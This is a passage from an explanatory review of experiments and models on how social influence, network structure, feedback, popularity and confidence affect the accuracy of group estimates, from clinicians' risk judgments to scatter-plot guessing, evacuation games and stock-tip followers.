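Here s is the standard deviation of the first answers. The term c is the standard deviation of the influence weights divided by their average, which measures how uneven influence is. The term r is the correlation between people's influence weights and their first answers. In the example, the final mean of 97.5 weights the first answer of 70 by about 0.31 and the first answer of 110 by about 0.69. So s is 20, c is 0.375 and r is 1, and their product is 7.5, which is how much the mean rose. Uneven influence therefore moves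 the mean only if it goes disproportionately to people whose first answers were on one side of the mean.

Becker checked whether accurate people revised less. Across 4,340 estimates, the correlation between the size of a person's first error and the size of their revision was 0.41. But there would be some correlation even if everyone had the same self-weight, because people who are far from the truth also tend to be far from their neighbours, so moving halfway towards them is a larger revision. Becker therefore compared people whose first answers were equally far from their neighbours' average. The remaining correlation, which he calls the revision coefficient, was 0.25. So accurate people tended to revise less than inaccurate people who faced the same amount of disagreement.

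In decentralized networks, groups improved more when their accurate members were more stubborn. Over 59 tasks, the correlation between a group's revision coefficient and the change in the error of its mean was −0.71. The correlation was weaker in centralized networks because the central person's answer mattered so much more. There it was −0.16, which is not significantly different from zero.

Nobody in the experiment knew who was accurate. The likely explanation is that people have some sense of how much they know. Earlier studies found that confident people tend to be more accurate on estimation questions, and Becker also cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data in which students closer to the truth revised less. On yes-or-no questions, however, confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. Becker suggests that talking may correct mistaken numerical estimates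 but entrench mistaken yes-or-no beliefs.

Even accurate people can make a group less accurate if they have too much influence. If the truth is 100 and three people answer 80, 90 and 130, their mean is exactly right, but a group that adopted the best individual answer, 90, would be off by 10. Pilgrim and Becker make the general point that the most accurate member of a group may still be less accurate than its mean.

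### A test with clinicians

In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on decisions that matter far more than estimates of candy in a jar. In it, 2,941 practising clinicians used an app to read descriptions of patients. For one patient with a possible heart problem, for example, they estimated the risk of a major cardiac event within six weeks, from 0 to 100, and then chose between discharging the patient and two forms of admission. The experiment used seven cases, all of a kind known to produce mistakes, and clinicians could earn up to $40 for accuracy.

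The researchers ran 56 trials with decentralized networks and 28 control trials, each with places for 40 clinicians. Everyone answered three times. Between rounds, each clinician in a network saw the average of their four neighbours' risk estimates, but never saw anyone else's choice of treatment.

Average accuracy, which is 100 minus the error in percentage points, rose from 76.3 to 81.3 in the networks and from 76.8 to 79.3 in the control groups. The share of clinicians who chose the right treatment rose by 7.3 points in the networks and 4.3 in the control groups. So simply reconsidering their answers produced about half of the networks' gain in accuracy and more than half of their gain in correct treatment choices.

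The largest improvements came from clinicians who had started with the worst estimates.

| Accuracy of first estimate | Control, first | Control, final | Network, first | Network, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate quarter | 97.2 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 93.9 |
| Second quarter | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 87.8 |
| Third quarter | 71.1 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 79.0 |
| Least accurate quarter | 47.2 | 55.9 | 46.1 | 62.9 |

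The most accurate quarter of clinicians slipped by about 3 points in both the networks and the control groups, although Centola and colleagues write that the best clinicians did not get worse. Part of this decline is probably regression to the mean, since some people whose first estimates were excellent had been lucky, and changing a lucky guess usually makes it worse. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the best clinicians did not lose significantly more in the networks than they did alone. Regression to the mean must also account for some of the improvement among the least accurate clinicians, but they gained about twice as much in the networks as in the control groups. For treatment choices, too, the difference between conditions was significant only in the least accurate quarter.

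As in Becker's experiment, less accurate clinicians made larger revisions, and Centola and colleagues think this explains the improvement. They highlight a comparison between clinicians grouped by the accuracy of their first estimates. This is weaker evidence than Becker's partial correlation, because inaccurate clinicians' estimates also had further to move. The main results measure the accuracy of individual clinicians, so they don't show whether the average of all 40 estimates was more accurate before or after the exchange.

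The networks and control groups also differed in their share of men, who were 63 per cent of the clinicians in the networks and 74 per cent in the control groups. The paper reports no significant differences in clinicians' characteristics, but with samples this large, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance if the percentages cover everyone. It could reflect uneven drop-out. The gap is less worrying because the two conditions started with nearly the same accuracy.

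### When members improve and the group does not

Much of the earlier disagreement came from comparing different outcomes. Studies of advice usually measure whether individuals improve, while studies of networks usually measure the accuracy of the group's mean. Pilgrim and Becker connect the two with the diversity prediction theorem. When diversity falls, members get worse on average only if the squared error of the group's mean rises by more than diversity falls.

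Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers to see how often each outcome occurs. In each trial, one group answered one question. Diversity fell in 90 per cent of trials and rose in 9 per cent. When the group's mean became more accurate, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse in every kind of network. When the mean became less accurate, this was still true after open discussion and after people exchanged numbers in decentralized networks, but in centralized networks people who revised did no better or worse than chance. So hearing other answers looks fairly safe for someone who then has to make a decision alone.

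Experts might seem to be the exception. Pilgrim and Becker analyse an expert who mixes their own estimate, with a self-weight of w, with an independent estimate from the group. If neither is biased, the expert improves on average as long as

expert's error variance > ((1 − w)/(1 + w)) × group's error variance

An expert who gives their own answer a weight of 0.5 and the group's answer the rest becomes more accurate unless the group's error variance is more than three times the expert's own. If the expert's answer gets a weight of 0.8, the threshold rises to nine times. A small enough weight on the group always helps, but an expert who badly underestimates their own advantage can give the group too much weight and become less accurate.

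Pilgrim and Becker judged each person's accuracy by the other questions they had answered, so that a lucky first guess would not be mistaken for skill. Even the most accurate people were more likely to improve than to get worse after hearing from others. However, the top quarter of participants in such experiments may include few real experts. Pilgrim and Becker also could not measure individual influence in most of these experiments, so they did not test the part of their theory that explains why some groups' means get worse.

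### Why the first answers matter

Centola's 2022 review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Becker's results for centralized networks fit this view, as does Golub and Jackson's condition that nobody's influence should stay large as a crowd grows. But Golub and Jackson's theorem assumes that first answers centre on the truth, and the Zurich students' answers were centred far from it. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling paper, had already argued that asking whether social influence helps or harms in general makes no sense, because the result depends on how accurate and diverse the initial answers are.

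Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, turned this idea into a formula that they could test:

group's final estimate = ω × (one person's answer) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all the answers)

The term ω is centralization. When ω is 0, everyone counts equally and the group's estimate is the plain mean, and when ω is 1, the group adopts one person's answer. Every member is equally likely to get the extra weight, however accurate they are.

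In a hypothetical example, the truth is 100 and five people answer 60, 80, 90, 110 and 460. Their mean is 160, which is 60 too high. One of them then gets an extra weight of one third.

| Answer with the extra weight | Group's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 126.7 | 26.7 |
| 80 | 133.3 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 136.7 | 36.7 |
| 110 | 143.3 | 43.3 |
| 460 | 260 | 160 |

The group does better than the plain mean in four cases out of five. The answer of 460 raises the mean, and giving extra weight to anyone else cuts that answer's share from one fifth to two fifteenths. If the fifth answer had been 160 instead of 460, the mean would have been exactly 100, and giving extra weight to anyone would have made the group less accurate.

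This example also exposes a weakness in the way Almaatouq and colleagues score the networks in their theory, which is by how often the centralized estimate is closer to the truth. The five distances in the table average 60, the same as for the plain mean, because one very bad case cancels four moderately good ones. By squared error, centralization is clearly worse. When the central person is random, the expected squared error is

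(mean − truth)² + ω² × diversity

which is 3,600 + 2,529 here, compared with 3,600 for the plain mean. The added term can never be negative. So a random central person always raises the expected squared error, even when the group is more likely than not to benefit. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of scoring errors can give different results. A group that seldom faces disastrous errors, or can survive them, might reasonably prefer to be closer most of the time. (The median of the five answers is 90, which beats every estimate in the table and requires no conversation at all.)

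In simulations with 50 people and an extra weight of one third, centralization was more likely to help when people tended to overestimate or when their answers were very spread out. It was more likely to harm when people tended to underestimate and their answers were close together.

Almaatouq and colleagues then reanalysed four experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. The data covered 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 tasks. For each task, they compared how well the first answers fitted a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and has thin tails, and a log-normal one, which has a long tail of high values. Their measure R is 0 if the normal distribution is certainly the better fit, 1 if the log-normal one is, and 0.5 if the two fit equally well. For most tasks, the first answers were closer to log-normal.

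Interaction was more likely to improve the group's mean when R was higher. Groups that had interacted had smaller errors than groups that had not when R was above about 0.5, and larger errors when it was below that.

The reanalysis did not measure how much influence anyone had. It treats a group's average before talking as perfectly decentralized and assumes that interaction can only make influence more uneven, because some people are more talkative, persuasive or stubborn. A plain mean does weight everyone equally by definition, so influence can hardly become more even from there. But this means "centralized" covers every group that interacted, including Becker's networks with equal ties. The result is strong evidence that the distribution of first answers affects whether interaction helps, but only indirect evidence about centralization.

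The reanalysis's explanation is also hard to distinguish from Becker's. If the person at 460 lowers their estimate and the other four keep theirs, the mean falls towards the truth. That might happen because extra weight on a typical person dilutes the outlier, or because a person with a wild guess knows that the guess is wild. Almaatouq and colleagues list the case where accurate people are more likely to be central as a question for future work.

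The distribution of the answers helps explain the Zurich result. Lorenz and colleagues judged groups by the geometric mean, which was often fairly close to the truth from the start. The reanalysis used the arithmetic mean of the same students' answers. A few huge guesses had pushed that mean far too high, so it had much more room to improve.

Other work also suggests that the effect of social influence varies from case to case. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, which collected more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 participants, found that crowds did much better on some questions than on others, and that social influence sometimes led to herding and worse crowd answers. *When Does Communication Help?* (2026) describes artificial networks, with no human participants, that share the same spectrum, the set of numbers that governs how quickly repeated averaging brings beliefs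 together. Communication has opposite effects on accuracy in these networks, so knowing a network's spectrum is not enough to tell whether communication helps.

### Exchanging numbers or talking

In most of these experiments people saw only numbers. This resembles the Delphi method, in which people answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and revise. Committees usually talk instead, and the evidence is mixed on which is better. Becker describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion improved estimates but written feedback did not. However, the groups were very small, and the people who worked alone answered only once, so some of the benefit of discussion may have come from the chance to think again.

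Talking gives people more ways to become influential. In the model of discussion by Moussaïd and colleagues, one person speaks at a time, and everyone else moves their estimate part of the way towards the speaker's, which doesn't change. Suppose the true answer is 100, three people start with estimates of 70, 90 and 110, and listeners always move halfway. If the person at 70 speaks first, the others move to 80 and 90, and the group's mean drops from 90 to 80. If the person at 110 speaks first, the others move to 90 and 100, and the mean rises to 100. In both cases everyone is equally open to everyone else, but the first speaker has more influence.

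Becker and colleagues therefore treat open discussion as a centralized network in which the central person emerges during the conversation. If that person is no more accurate than the others, their chance of pulling the group in the right direction equals the share, φ, of members whose first answers are on the same side of the mean as the truth. For the answers 60, 80, 90, 110 and 460, φ is four in five if the truth is below the mean of 160. Discussion should tend to help when φ is above one half and do harm when it is below. This is an approximation, because a person on the correct side can still pull the mean past the truth. The group improves only if its mean moves less than twice its original distance from the truth. The mean usually stays within that limit in experiments, where even central people move the group only a little.

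Becker and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 4,000 people recruited online, in 200 groups of 20. Each group answered one of ten questions. Half of the groups discussed their question in a chat room for three minutes. The other half spent the same time exchanging numerical answers, and saw everyone's answers and their average before each of four revisions. The researchers also reanalysed four earlier experiments, only one of which used discussion.

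| Groups whose mean became more accurate | Earlier experiments | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging numbers, all groups | 61% | 45% |
| Discussion, all groups | 55% | 54% |
| Discussion, most members on the truth's side | 66% | 69% |
| Discussion, most members on the other side | 36% | 40% |

For discussion, the pattern is much the same in both columns. As expected, groups were significantly more likely to improve when the person who sent the most messages had started with an answer on the same side of the mean as the truth. Talkative people were not noticeably more accurate than quiet ones, with correlations of −0.01 in the earlier data and 0.05 in the new experiment. Becker and colleagues also expected φ to matter more in groups where a few people did most of the talking. The results were in that direction but too uncertain to confirm it.

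The figure of 45 per cent counts against the claim that exchanging numbers in a decentralized network reliably improves a group's mean. With 100 groups, it is compatible with no effect, but it does not reproduce the improvement that Becker, Brackbill and Centola had found. As in that earlier study, groups improved when their more accurate members were more stubborn, and got worse when their less accurate members were. So the revision coefficient seems to explain well which groups improve, but it is not reliably positive. Becker and colleagues suggest that something about their questions may have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, and add that chance alone could explain the result.

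The evidence on which format to choose is also weaker than the evidence that φ matters for discussion. In both the new experiment and the earlier data, discussion did better than exchanging numbers when most members were on the truth's side, and worse when most were on the other side. The first difference only approached significance in the new experiment and was far from significant in the earlier data. The second was clear only in the earlier data, where the two formats had also involved different questions.

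Whether people see every answer or only the average may matter less. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared groups shown all the individual answers with groups shown only an average, and found similar gains in accuracy. In Zurich, by contrast, the truth ended up further from the middle of the answers when students saw only the average.

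A committee can calculate R from its members' first answers, but it can't calculate φ beforehand because that requires knowing the truth. Almaatouq and colleagues point out that similar estimation tasks tend to produce similar distributions, so a team that makes the same kind of estimate every month could use its past results to decide how much its members should talk before answering. That advice is based mostly on studies of anonymous strangers working together for a few minutes. Becker and colleagues expect status and group norms to make influence even more uneven in a real organisation, and the effect of discussion to vary widely from task to task.

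## What happens when people can choose whom to listen to?

In a network with fixed ties, it is largely luck whether the people with the most listeners are also the best informed. If people can choose their neighbours and find out who has been right, they can listen to those who have been most accurate. Almaatouq and colleagues tested whether groups do this and whether it makes them more accurate. They ran two experiments, with 719 and 702 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

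### The scatter-plot experiments

The participants worked in groups of 12 and estimated the correlation in 20 scatter plots, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (every point on a straight line). In each round, everyone first guessed alone. People in a network then saw their neighbours' guesses and could revise their own, while watching their neighbours do the same. Feedback followed the final guesses, and people in dynamic networks could then choose whom to follow in the next round. Participants earned more money for more accurate final guesses.

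All twelve plots in a round had the same true correlation, but some were harder to read than others. The researchers created three levels of quality by varying the number of points, adding outliers or bending the pattern. They did not tell anyone how good their own or other people's plots were. Each participant stayed at one level for ten rounds. At round 11 the researchers reshuffled the levels, so someone with clear plots might now get poor ones. A group that had found its best-informed members by round 10 then had to find new ones.

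| Experiment | Condition | Ties | Scores shown after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Solo | None | Own |
| First | Static network | Three random neighbours throughout | Everybody's |
| First | Dynamic network | Up to three, chosen anew each round | Everybody's |
| Second | Solo | None | None |
| Second | No feedback | Up to three, chosen anew each round | None |
| Second | Own feedback | Up to three, chosen anew each round | Own |
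| Second | Full feedback | Up to three, chosen anew each round | Everybody's |

The full-feedback condition repeats the dynamic condition of the first experiment, and the two produced very similar errors. But no group combined fixed ties with a lack of feedback, so the experiments cannot show whether people who choose neighbours without feedback do better or worse than people who keep the neighbours they started with.

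### What choice and feedback added

In both experiments, networks of every kind were more accurate than the same number of people working alone. Dynamic networks with full feedback had the lowest errors. Almaatouq and colleagues also looked separately at rounds 6–10 and 16–20, the "adapted periods", because by then the networks had had five rounds to adjust to the original or reshuffled plots.

| Reduction in error | Individual, all rounds | Collective, all rounds | Individual, adapted periods | Collective, adapted periods |
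|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic instead of static ties, with full feedback | 17% | 18% | 36% | 40% |
| Own score instead of no feedback, with dynamic ties | 7% (not significant) | 11% (not significant) | 21% | 29% |
| Everybody's scores instead of only one's own, with dynamic ties | 20% | 16% | 32% | 29% |

The percentage reductions in error for the adapted periods are large partly because the comparison groups also made smaller errors in those rounds. *The Wisdom of the Network* (Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the differences in points of correlation. Dynamic ties reduced individual error by 0.038 over all rounds and by 0.053 in the adapted periods. The absolute reduction was therefore about 40 per cent larger in the adapted periods, although the percentage reduction more than doubled.

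In the same tables, moving from solo work to a static network reduced individual error by 0.056 over all rounds, and being able to choose neighbours reduced it by a further 0.038. In the adapted periods, the two reductions were about the same, at 0.057 and 0.053. Choosing neighbours therefore helped more once the group had had time to learn who was worth following.

Feedback determined whether groups kept improving. Compared with people working alone, groups with dynamic ties and either kind of feedback became more accurate from round to round, both before and after the reshuffle. Groups with static ties stayed more accurate than solo workers by a steady margin. Without feedback, individuals in dynamic networks may have done somewhat worse after the reshuffle, but that trend was not significant.

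The gains must have come from how participants used one another's guesses, because working in a network did not make them better at reading scatter plots. Their first guesses in each round, made before they saw anyone else's, were no more accurate than those of people who worked alone.

### How influence reached the accurate members

A group can improve when its members change whom they follow. The correlation between a person's performance and their number of followers was 0.62 in the full-feedback condition, 0.3 when people saw only their own scores, and 0.2 when they saw none. The networks started with evenly spread ties and grew more centralized as people converged on the top scorers. In the earlier version's figures for groups with feedback, centralization averaged about 0.58 before the reshuffle and about 0.53 in the four rounds after it, on the scale where a star network scores 1.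 People seem to have spread their attention more widely for a while before settling on new favourites.

Centralization harmed many of the groups in which the researchers had picked the central person at random. Here it helped because followers picked the central people for their accuracy. To see the difference, suppose that the errors in a group of 12 are independent and unbiased. Four members have an error variance of 1, four have 4 and four have 9. If all of them have equal influence, the expected squared error of the group's estimate is (4 + 16 + 36)/144, or 0.39. If the four best-informed members share all the influence equally, it falls to 4/16, or 0.25. But if just one of those four has all the influence, it rises to 1. The group gains by concentrating influence on accurate people as long as it leaves several of them to average. (The researchers' own analysis of averaging only the best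 few members found the same kind of trade-off.)

Changing ties cannot explain all of the improvement, because the best members of the groups improved too. Copying the best member would have let everyone else catch up, but the best member had nobody better to copy.

The size of this improvement depends on how one defines the best member. When Almaatouq and colleagues ranked people by their final guesses over all rounds, the best members in the first experiment's networks had reduced their error by about 20 per cent. In the second experiment the reductions were 30 per cent with full feedback, 21 per cent with own feedback and 15 per cent without feedback, though the last was not quite significant. This ranking favours people whose revisions happened to turn out well. When the researchers ranked people by their first guesses instead, the best members improved by about 7 per cent in the first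 experiment and 12 per cent with full feedback, and did not improve in the other two conditions. This second ranking favours people whose first guesses were lucky, which biases it in the opposite direction. The true benefit probably lies between the two sets of figures.

The best members probably improved because of self-weight, the weight people give their own guesses. In all the networks, people tended to keep their first guess when it was accurate and to move towards their neighbours' guesses when it was not. The best member over 20 rounds is seldom the best in every round. Suppose the true correlation in one plot is 0.40, and the best member overall guesses 0.60 while a neighbour guesses 0.45. If the best member is unsure and moves halfway to the neighbour's guess, the answer becomes 0.525 and the error falls from 0.20 to 0.125. If the best member guesses 0.42 on the next plot, feels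 sure and keeps that guess, the neighbour's worse guess does not increase the error.

Self-weight also helps to explain the effect of seeing only one's own score. Popularity tracked performance about as weakly in groups with own feedback as in groups with none, yet only the groups with own feedback adapted. People cannot learn directly from their own scores which neighbours are good, but they can learn how far to trust their own guesses. With either kind of feedback, self-weight came to match accuracy more closely over the rounds, and this match gradually recovered after the reshuffle. The experiments varied ties and feedback but not self-weight, so they do not show how much of the total improvement each mechanism produced.

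### How quickly should people switch?

Someone who drops a neighbour after one bad guess will often be reacting to bad luck, but waiting for a long record may mean following a person whose information has become poor. Almaatouq and colleagues studied this trade-off in a simulation.

Each simulated person, or agent, begins a round with a private estimate and then averages twice over the agents it pays attention to, as in the DeGroot model. It has a fixed number of shares of attention to give out. After the round, the agents compare their average errors over a number of recent rounds. Write eᵢ for the amount by which agent i's average error exceeds that of the best agent. Then

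chance that agent i withdraws a share of attention from agent j = √(eᵢ × eⱼ)

If eᵢ is 0.16 and eⱼ is 0.36, the chance is 0.24. The best agent has an e of 0, so it never drops anyone and nobody drops it. A freed share goes to a new agent with a probability proportional to (1 − e)², so the best agent is four times as likely to receive it as an agent with an e of 0.5.

The fewer past rounds the average includes, the faster agents rewire. If errors vary independently from round to round, an average over two rounds contains about 2.2 times as much random variation as an average over ten, so agents with short memories often switch because of chance differences. But five rounds after a reshuffle, half the rounds in a ten-round average still predate it, while a two-round average includes only rounds since the change. In the simulations, fast rewiring worked well when reshuffles were frequent, while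 slow rewiring eventually reached lower errors when they were rare. A group therefore can't know the best speed unless it knows how often its members' information changes.

The researchers also added random noise to the scores that agents saw for one another. As the noise grew, the dynamic network lost its advantage until it did no better than a simple average of independent guesses. The harm was this mild because the noise was random. Scores that consistently favoured the wrong agents would have given those agents extra influence. The model also assumes that agents choose whom to listen to based on accuracy, so it can show the effects of that habit but not whether people have it. The evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

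### Learning to pass on a warning

The scatter-plot participants received a new guess from each neighbour in every round and risked nothing by listening. Shirado (2022) studied a harder situation in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*. In his experiment, 2,786 people in 180 groups averaging about 15 players played four rounds of an evacuation game.

Every player started a round with $1. A disaster might strike before the round ended, at a time nobody knew. Players could pay 50 cents to evacuate at any moment, and those who stayed would lose everything if the disaster struck. One player, the informant, knew whether it would. In groups with networks, players could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their followers, and everyone who escaped the disaster earned 5 cents for each other player who chose correctly. In the dynamic networks, the software let each player add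 or drop some ties between rounds, and showed how the other person in each tie had done in the last round.

At first, uninformed players in the networks spread false reassurance by sending many more safe signals than danger signals. The safe signals drowned out the informant's warning. In the first round, only about a fifth of players evacuated when a disaster was coming, whether or not they were in a network. Players in all conditions improved over time, and those in dynamic networks improved most.

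| | No network | Static network | Dynamic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in round 4 | 59% | 67% | 77% |
| Rise in evacuations over the four rounds when a disaster was coming | 22 points | 33 points | 47 points |

The dynamic networks were clearly better than no network on both measures. The evidence that they were better than static networks is weaker, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the round-4 figures overlap. Rewiring also made the sessions longer, and slightly more players dropped out. Even so, the advantage over groups without networks remained when Shirado controlled for group size.

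Players chose ties by past accuracy, much as the scatter-plot participants had. They accepted a new tie 78 per cent of the time when the other person had chosen correctly in the last round, and 51 per cent of the time otherwise. When given the chance to drop a tie, they dropped 23 per cent of players who had chosen correctly and 49 per cent of the others. As a result, informants gained followers.

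In 20 further groups, Shirado gave the role of informant to a random player in each round. People rewired in almost the same way, and their networks had similar density and path lengths, but informants no longer had more followers than anyone else and the groups improved less. Following people who were right last time helps only if they also have better information next time. In the scatter-plot experiment, a person's quality level stayed the same for ten rounds, which gave followers plenty of time to benefit.

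Shirado then copied 40 networks that experienced players had built by round 4 and put 567 newcomers into them, with the informants in the same well-connected positions. When a disaster was coming, the newcomers did no better than the original players had done in their first round. So a good network is not enough if the people in it don't respond to warnings. In the main experiment, players who had lived through a disaster were more willing to pass on a warning and to evacuate. But the newcomers had no experience of either disasters or their neighbours, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

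### Following a moving target

In both experiments, people made and broke ties by clicking between rounds, but in ordinary life people often choose whom to attend to from moment to moment, just by looking. Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of choice in *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*. They had 621 people, either alone or in groups of five, spend 15 minutes in a three-dimensional online world trying to find and follow an invisible moving disc. A player earned more points per second the closer they were to its centre, and a detector showed the player's current rate.

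Players could see only the people they were facing, so turning round changed whom they could see. In some groups, a coloured beam above each person showed how many points that person was currently earning. In others, players could not see anyone's earnings, and in still others, they could pay a small amount to display their own.

| Points compared with people alone (90% interval) | Slow disc | Fast disc |
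|---|---|---|
| Others' earnings hidden | +1,287 (−791 to +3,366) | −835 (−1,654 to −36) |
| Players choose whether to display earnings | +3,138 (+1,126 to +5,079) | −299 (−1,170 to +538) |
| Everyone's earnings visible | +5,236 (+3,374 to +7,130) | +1,710 (+573 to +2,804) |

With the fast disc, groups whose members could see where others were but not how well they were doing scored worse than people on their own. In the scatter-plot experiments, even groups without feedback did better than solo workers. A difference between the tasks may explain this. The scatter-plot participants guessed privately before seeing their neighbours' guesses, so listening to others did not interfere with their own thinking. The disc players had to watch their detector and the other players at the same time, and they could lose the disc by following somebody who was in the wrong place, or who had been in the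 right place a few seconds earlier.

Visible earnings helped because players could use them to decide when to look at others and whom to follow. When one player found the fast disc, the others turned towards that player within about ten seconds, much more so than in groups with hidden earnings. Players who could see earnings also responded more strongly to the positions and movements of players who were doing better than them. Even when earnings were hidden, players managed some of this with the slow disc by inferring success from behaviour, but they did not with the fast disc.

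These groups did better than the average person alone but no better than the best individuals, a weaker result than in the scatter-plot experiments. In simulations by Chirkov and colleagues with 3 to 99 agents, the risk of harmful herding grew with group size when agents followed others regardless of success. Larger groups therefore seem to need good information about success even more than small ones.

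### Popularity in place of accuracy

People in these experiments quickly received accurate information about who had done well. Outside experiments, people often have only indirect signs of this, such as how many followers someone has. Popularity can be a useful sign if earlier followers had good reasons for their choice, but it can be almost worthless if they were also following the crowd.

People can take this into account when they know where the popularity came from. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) had groups of up to ten people answer 100 quiz questions, with the option of copying someone else's answer. During the first 40 questions, people who wanted to copy could see the others' scores in some groups, but only random identity numbers in others. For the last 60 questions, people in both kinds of group could look up either identity numbers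 or how often each person had been copied earlier. They preferred the copying record only when the earlier copying had been based on scores. People in a third set of groups could choose between scores and copying records, and they preferred scores.

The more common problem is that earlier followers knew only a little. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*. Participants in groups of ten judged whether a display of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow dots. They then had to choose a group member whose judgment to copy. They saw how often each member had been copied so far and how accurate each had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials, depending on the group.

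| Trials in the accuracy record | Weight on popularity relative to accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

People who had only one trial to go on relied mainly on popularity, and more heavily than people in other groups, because a single trial is a poor guide to skill. If one member is right 75 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent, their records on a single trial will be the same about half the time, and the weaker member will look better 14 per cent of the time. But popularity was also least informative in these groups. Its estimated relationship with skill was only 0.08, with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.41 in groups that saw ten trials, and some members with little skill became very popular.

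Popularity also reinforces itself, unlike accuracy. Morgan and colleagues estimated that a person's pull grows with the number of times they have been copied, raised to the power of 2.76, so someone copied twice as often has nearly seven times the pull. In a simulation where nobody had any skill and distance did not matter, a power of 1.5 was enough for the whole population to defer to one person. Such a group fails Golub and Jackson's condition for a wise crowd because one person's influence doesn't shrink as the group grows, and that person may know no more than anyone else.

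Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that popular people can be less accurate than unpopular ones. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people who gave opinions about shares on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They compared how shares performed over the 20 trading days after each post with what standard models of share returns would predict. Because a good record may be luck, they estimated the mix of true skill levels that best explained all the records together.

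By this estimate, 28 per cent of the posters were skilled, 17 per cent had no skill and 55 per cent were "antiskilled", meaning that following their advice would have lost money relative to those models. Skilled posters had fewer followers than either other group. They also posted less often, and people who posted more attracted more followers. Share prices are public, so followers could in principle have checked anyone's record, but the records are extremely noisy. The average poster's measured monthly return was −0.67 per cent, and the average standard error was 4.35 percentage points, more than six times as large.

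Almaatouq and colleagues' simulation predicts that feedback this noisy would leave a dynamic network no better than a simple crowd. The StockTwits result is worse, because less skilled users received disproportionate attention. Random errors in judging skill would not cause this, but it can happen when followers respond to traits that accompany poor skill, such as constant posting or optimism. The data are observational, though, and people may follow someone for entertainment without acting on the advice. The platform's design may also have affected whom they noticed, so the pattern does not show what free choice alone would produce.

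### Confidence in place of accuracy

People also often rely on confidence when they lack a track record to judge by. In the scatter-plot experiments, accurate people were slightly more popular even when nobody saw any scores, perhaps because participants distrusted neighbours who contradicted their own confident guesses. But this slight preference was not enough to make those groups adapt.

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were less confident when their neighbours' answers were widely spread. They were more confident in groups whose members shared a stronger anchor, a value that estimates tend to stay near. The link between confidence and accuracy was in the expected direction but not quite statistically significant. If everybody starts from the same mistaken value, agreement may make them more confident without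 making them more accurate.

*Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026) simulates agents who repeatedly choose between two options, learn from the rewards, and see what their neighbours choose. Each agent's neighbours stay the same, but they influence it more when they are more confident. An agent is more confident when the evidence seems strong and it decides quickly.

A small lean towards one option can then die out or grow. If the agents start close to indifference and their learned values stay the same, each round multiplies the lean they have in common by λ/λ*. Here λ is the weight that agents put on their neighbours' choices, and

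λ* = σ²/(β × a × C₀)

where σ is the amount of noise in a decision, β is the sensitivity to differences in value, a is the amount of evidence an agent needs before deciding, and C₀ is an indifferent agent's confidence. If λ is 20 per cent below the threshold, a lean shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten rounds. If λ is 20 per cent above, it grows about sixfold. Higher confidence lowers the threshold, so less social influence is needed for a chance lean to take off.

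The formula does not determine whether the group ends up right, because agents also learn from their rewards. In the full simulations, moderate social influence helped groups correct mistakes faster, but strong influence sometimes locked them into the worse option after a few confident early errors. When Bontemps and Banerjee stopped confidence from affecting an agent's influence on others, groups settled on the wrong option less often. The agents were artificial, and the paper proposes experiments to test whether people respond to confidence in the same way.

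### People who want to be followed

Participants in the scatter-plot experiments gained nothing from having followers and could not lie about their scores. In the evacuation game, players earned money when others chose correctly, so they had a reason to be honest. But professional advisers, politicians and people who post about stocks often benefit from attention itself, or from what their followers do.

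In *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?*, advisers who stood to gain if a client chose a particular job recommended that job more often than advisers with nothing at stake. They also shared more of the information that supported it and withheld more of the information that conflicted with it. In a second study, advisers with a stake withheld more conflicting information only if they felt highly accountable, so feeling accountable did not protect clients. Clients can drop a bad adviser only if they find out what was withheld.

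When people can choose their advisers, the advisers may change what they say. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* describes a theory by Bayarri and DeGroot of how advisers should compete for clients who judge them by accuracy and confidence. Under this theory, an adviser who wants to be chosen should adjust their advice to their current influence, so they will not always report exactly what they believe. The scatter-plot experiments removed this incentive by paying people according to their own accuracy.

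The other favourable conditions are also hard to reproduce. Participants in groups of 12 could compare everyone's scores at a glance, and they learned the right answer within a minute or so of guessing. Someone choosing between economic forecasters may have thousands of candidates and wait years for each result, by which time the forecasters' information may have changed. Almaatouq and colleagues caution that small changes in incentives, framing or the identities of the participants could alter their results. They also suspect that when feedback is limited, people who see a distorted picture of what others think may stop looking for better-informed neighbours.

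## What happens when people keep ties with those who agree with them?

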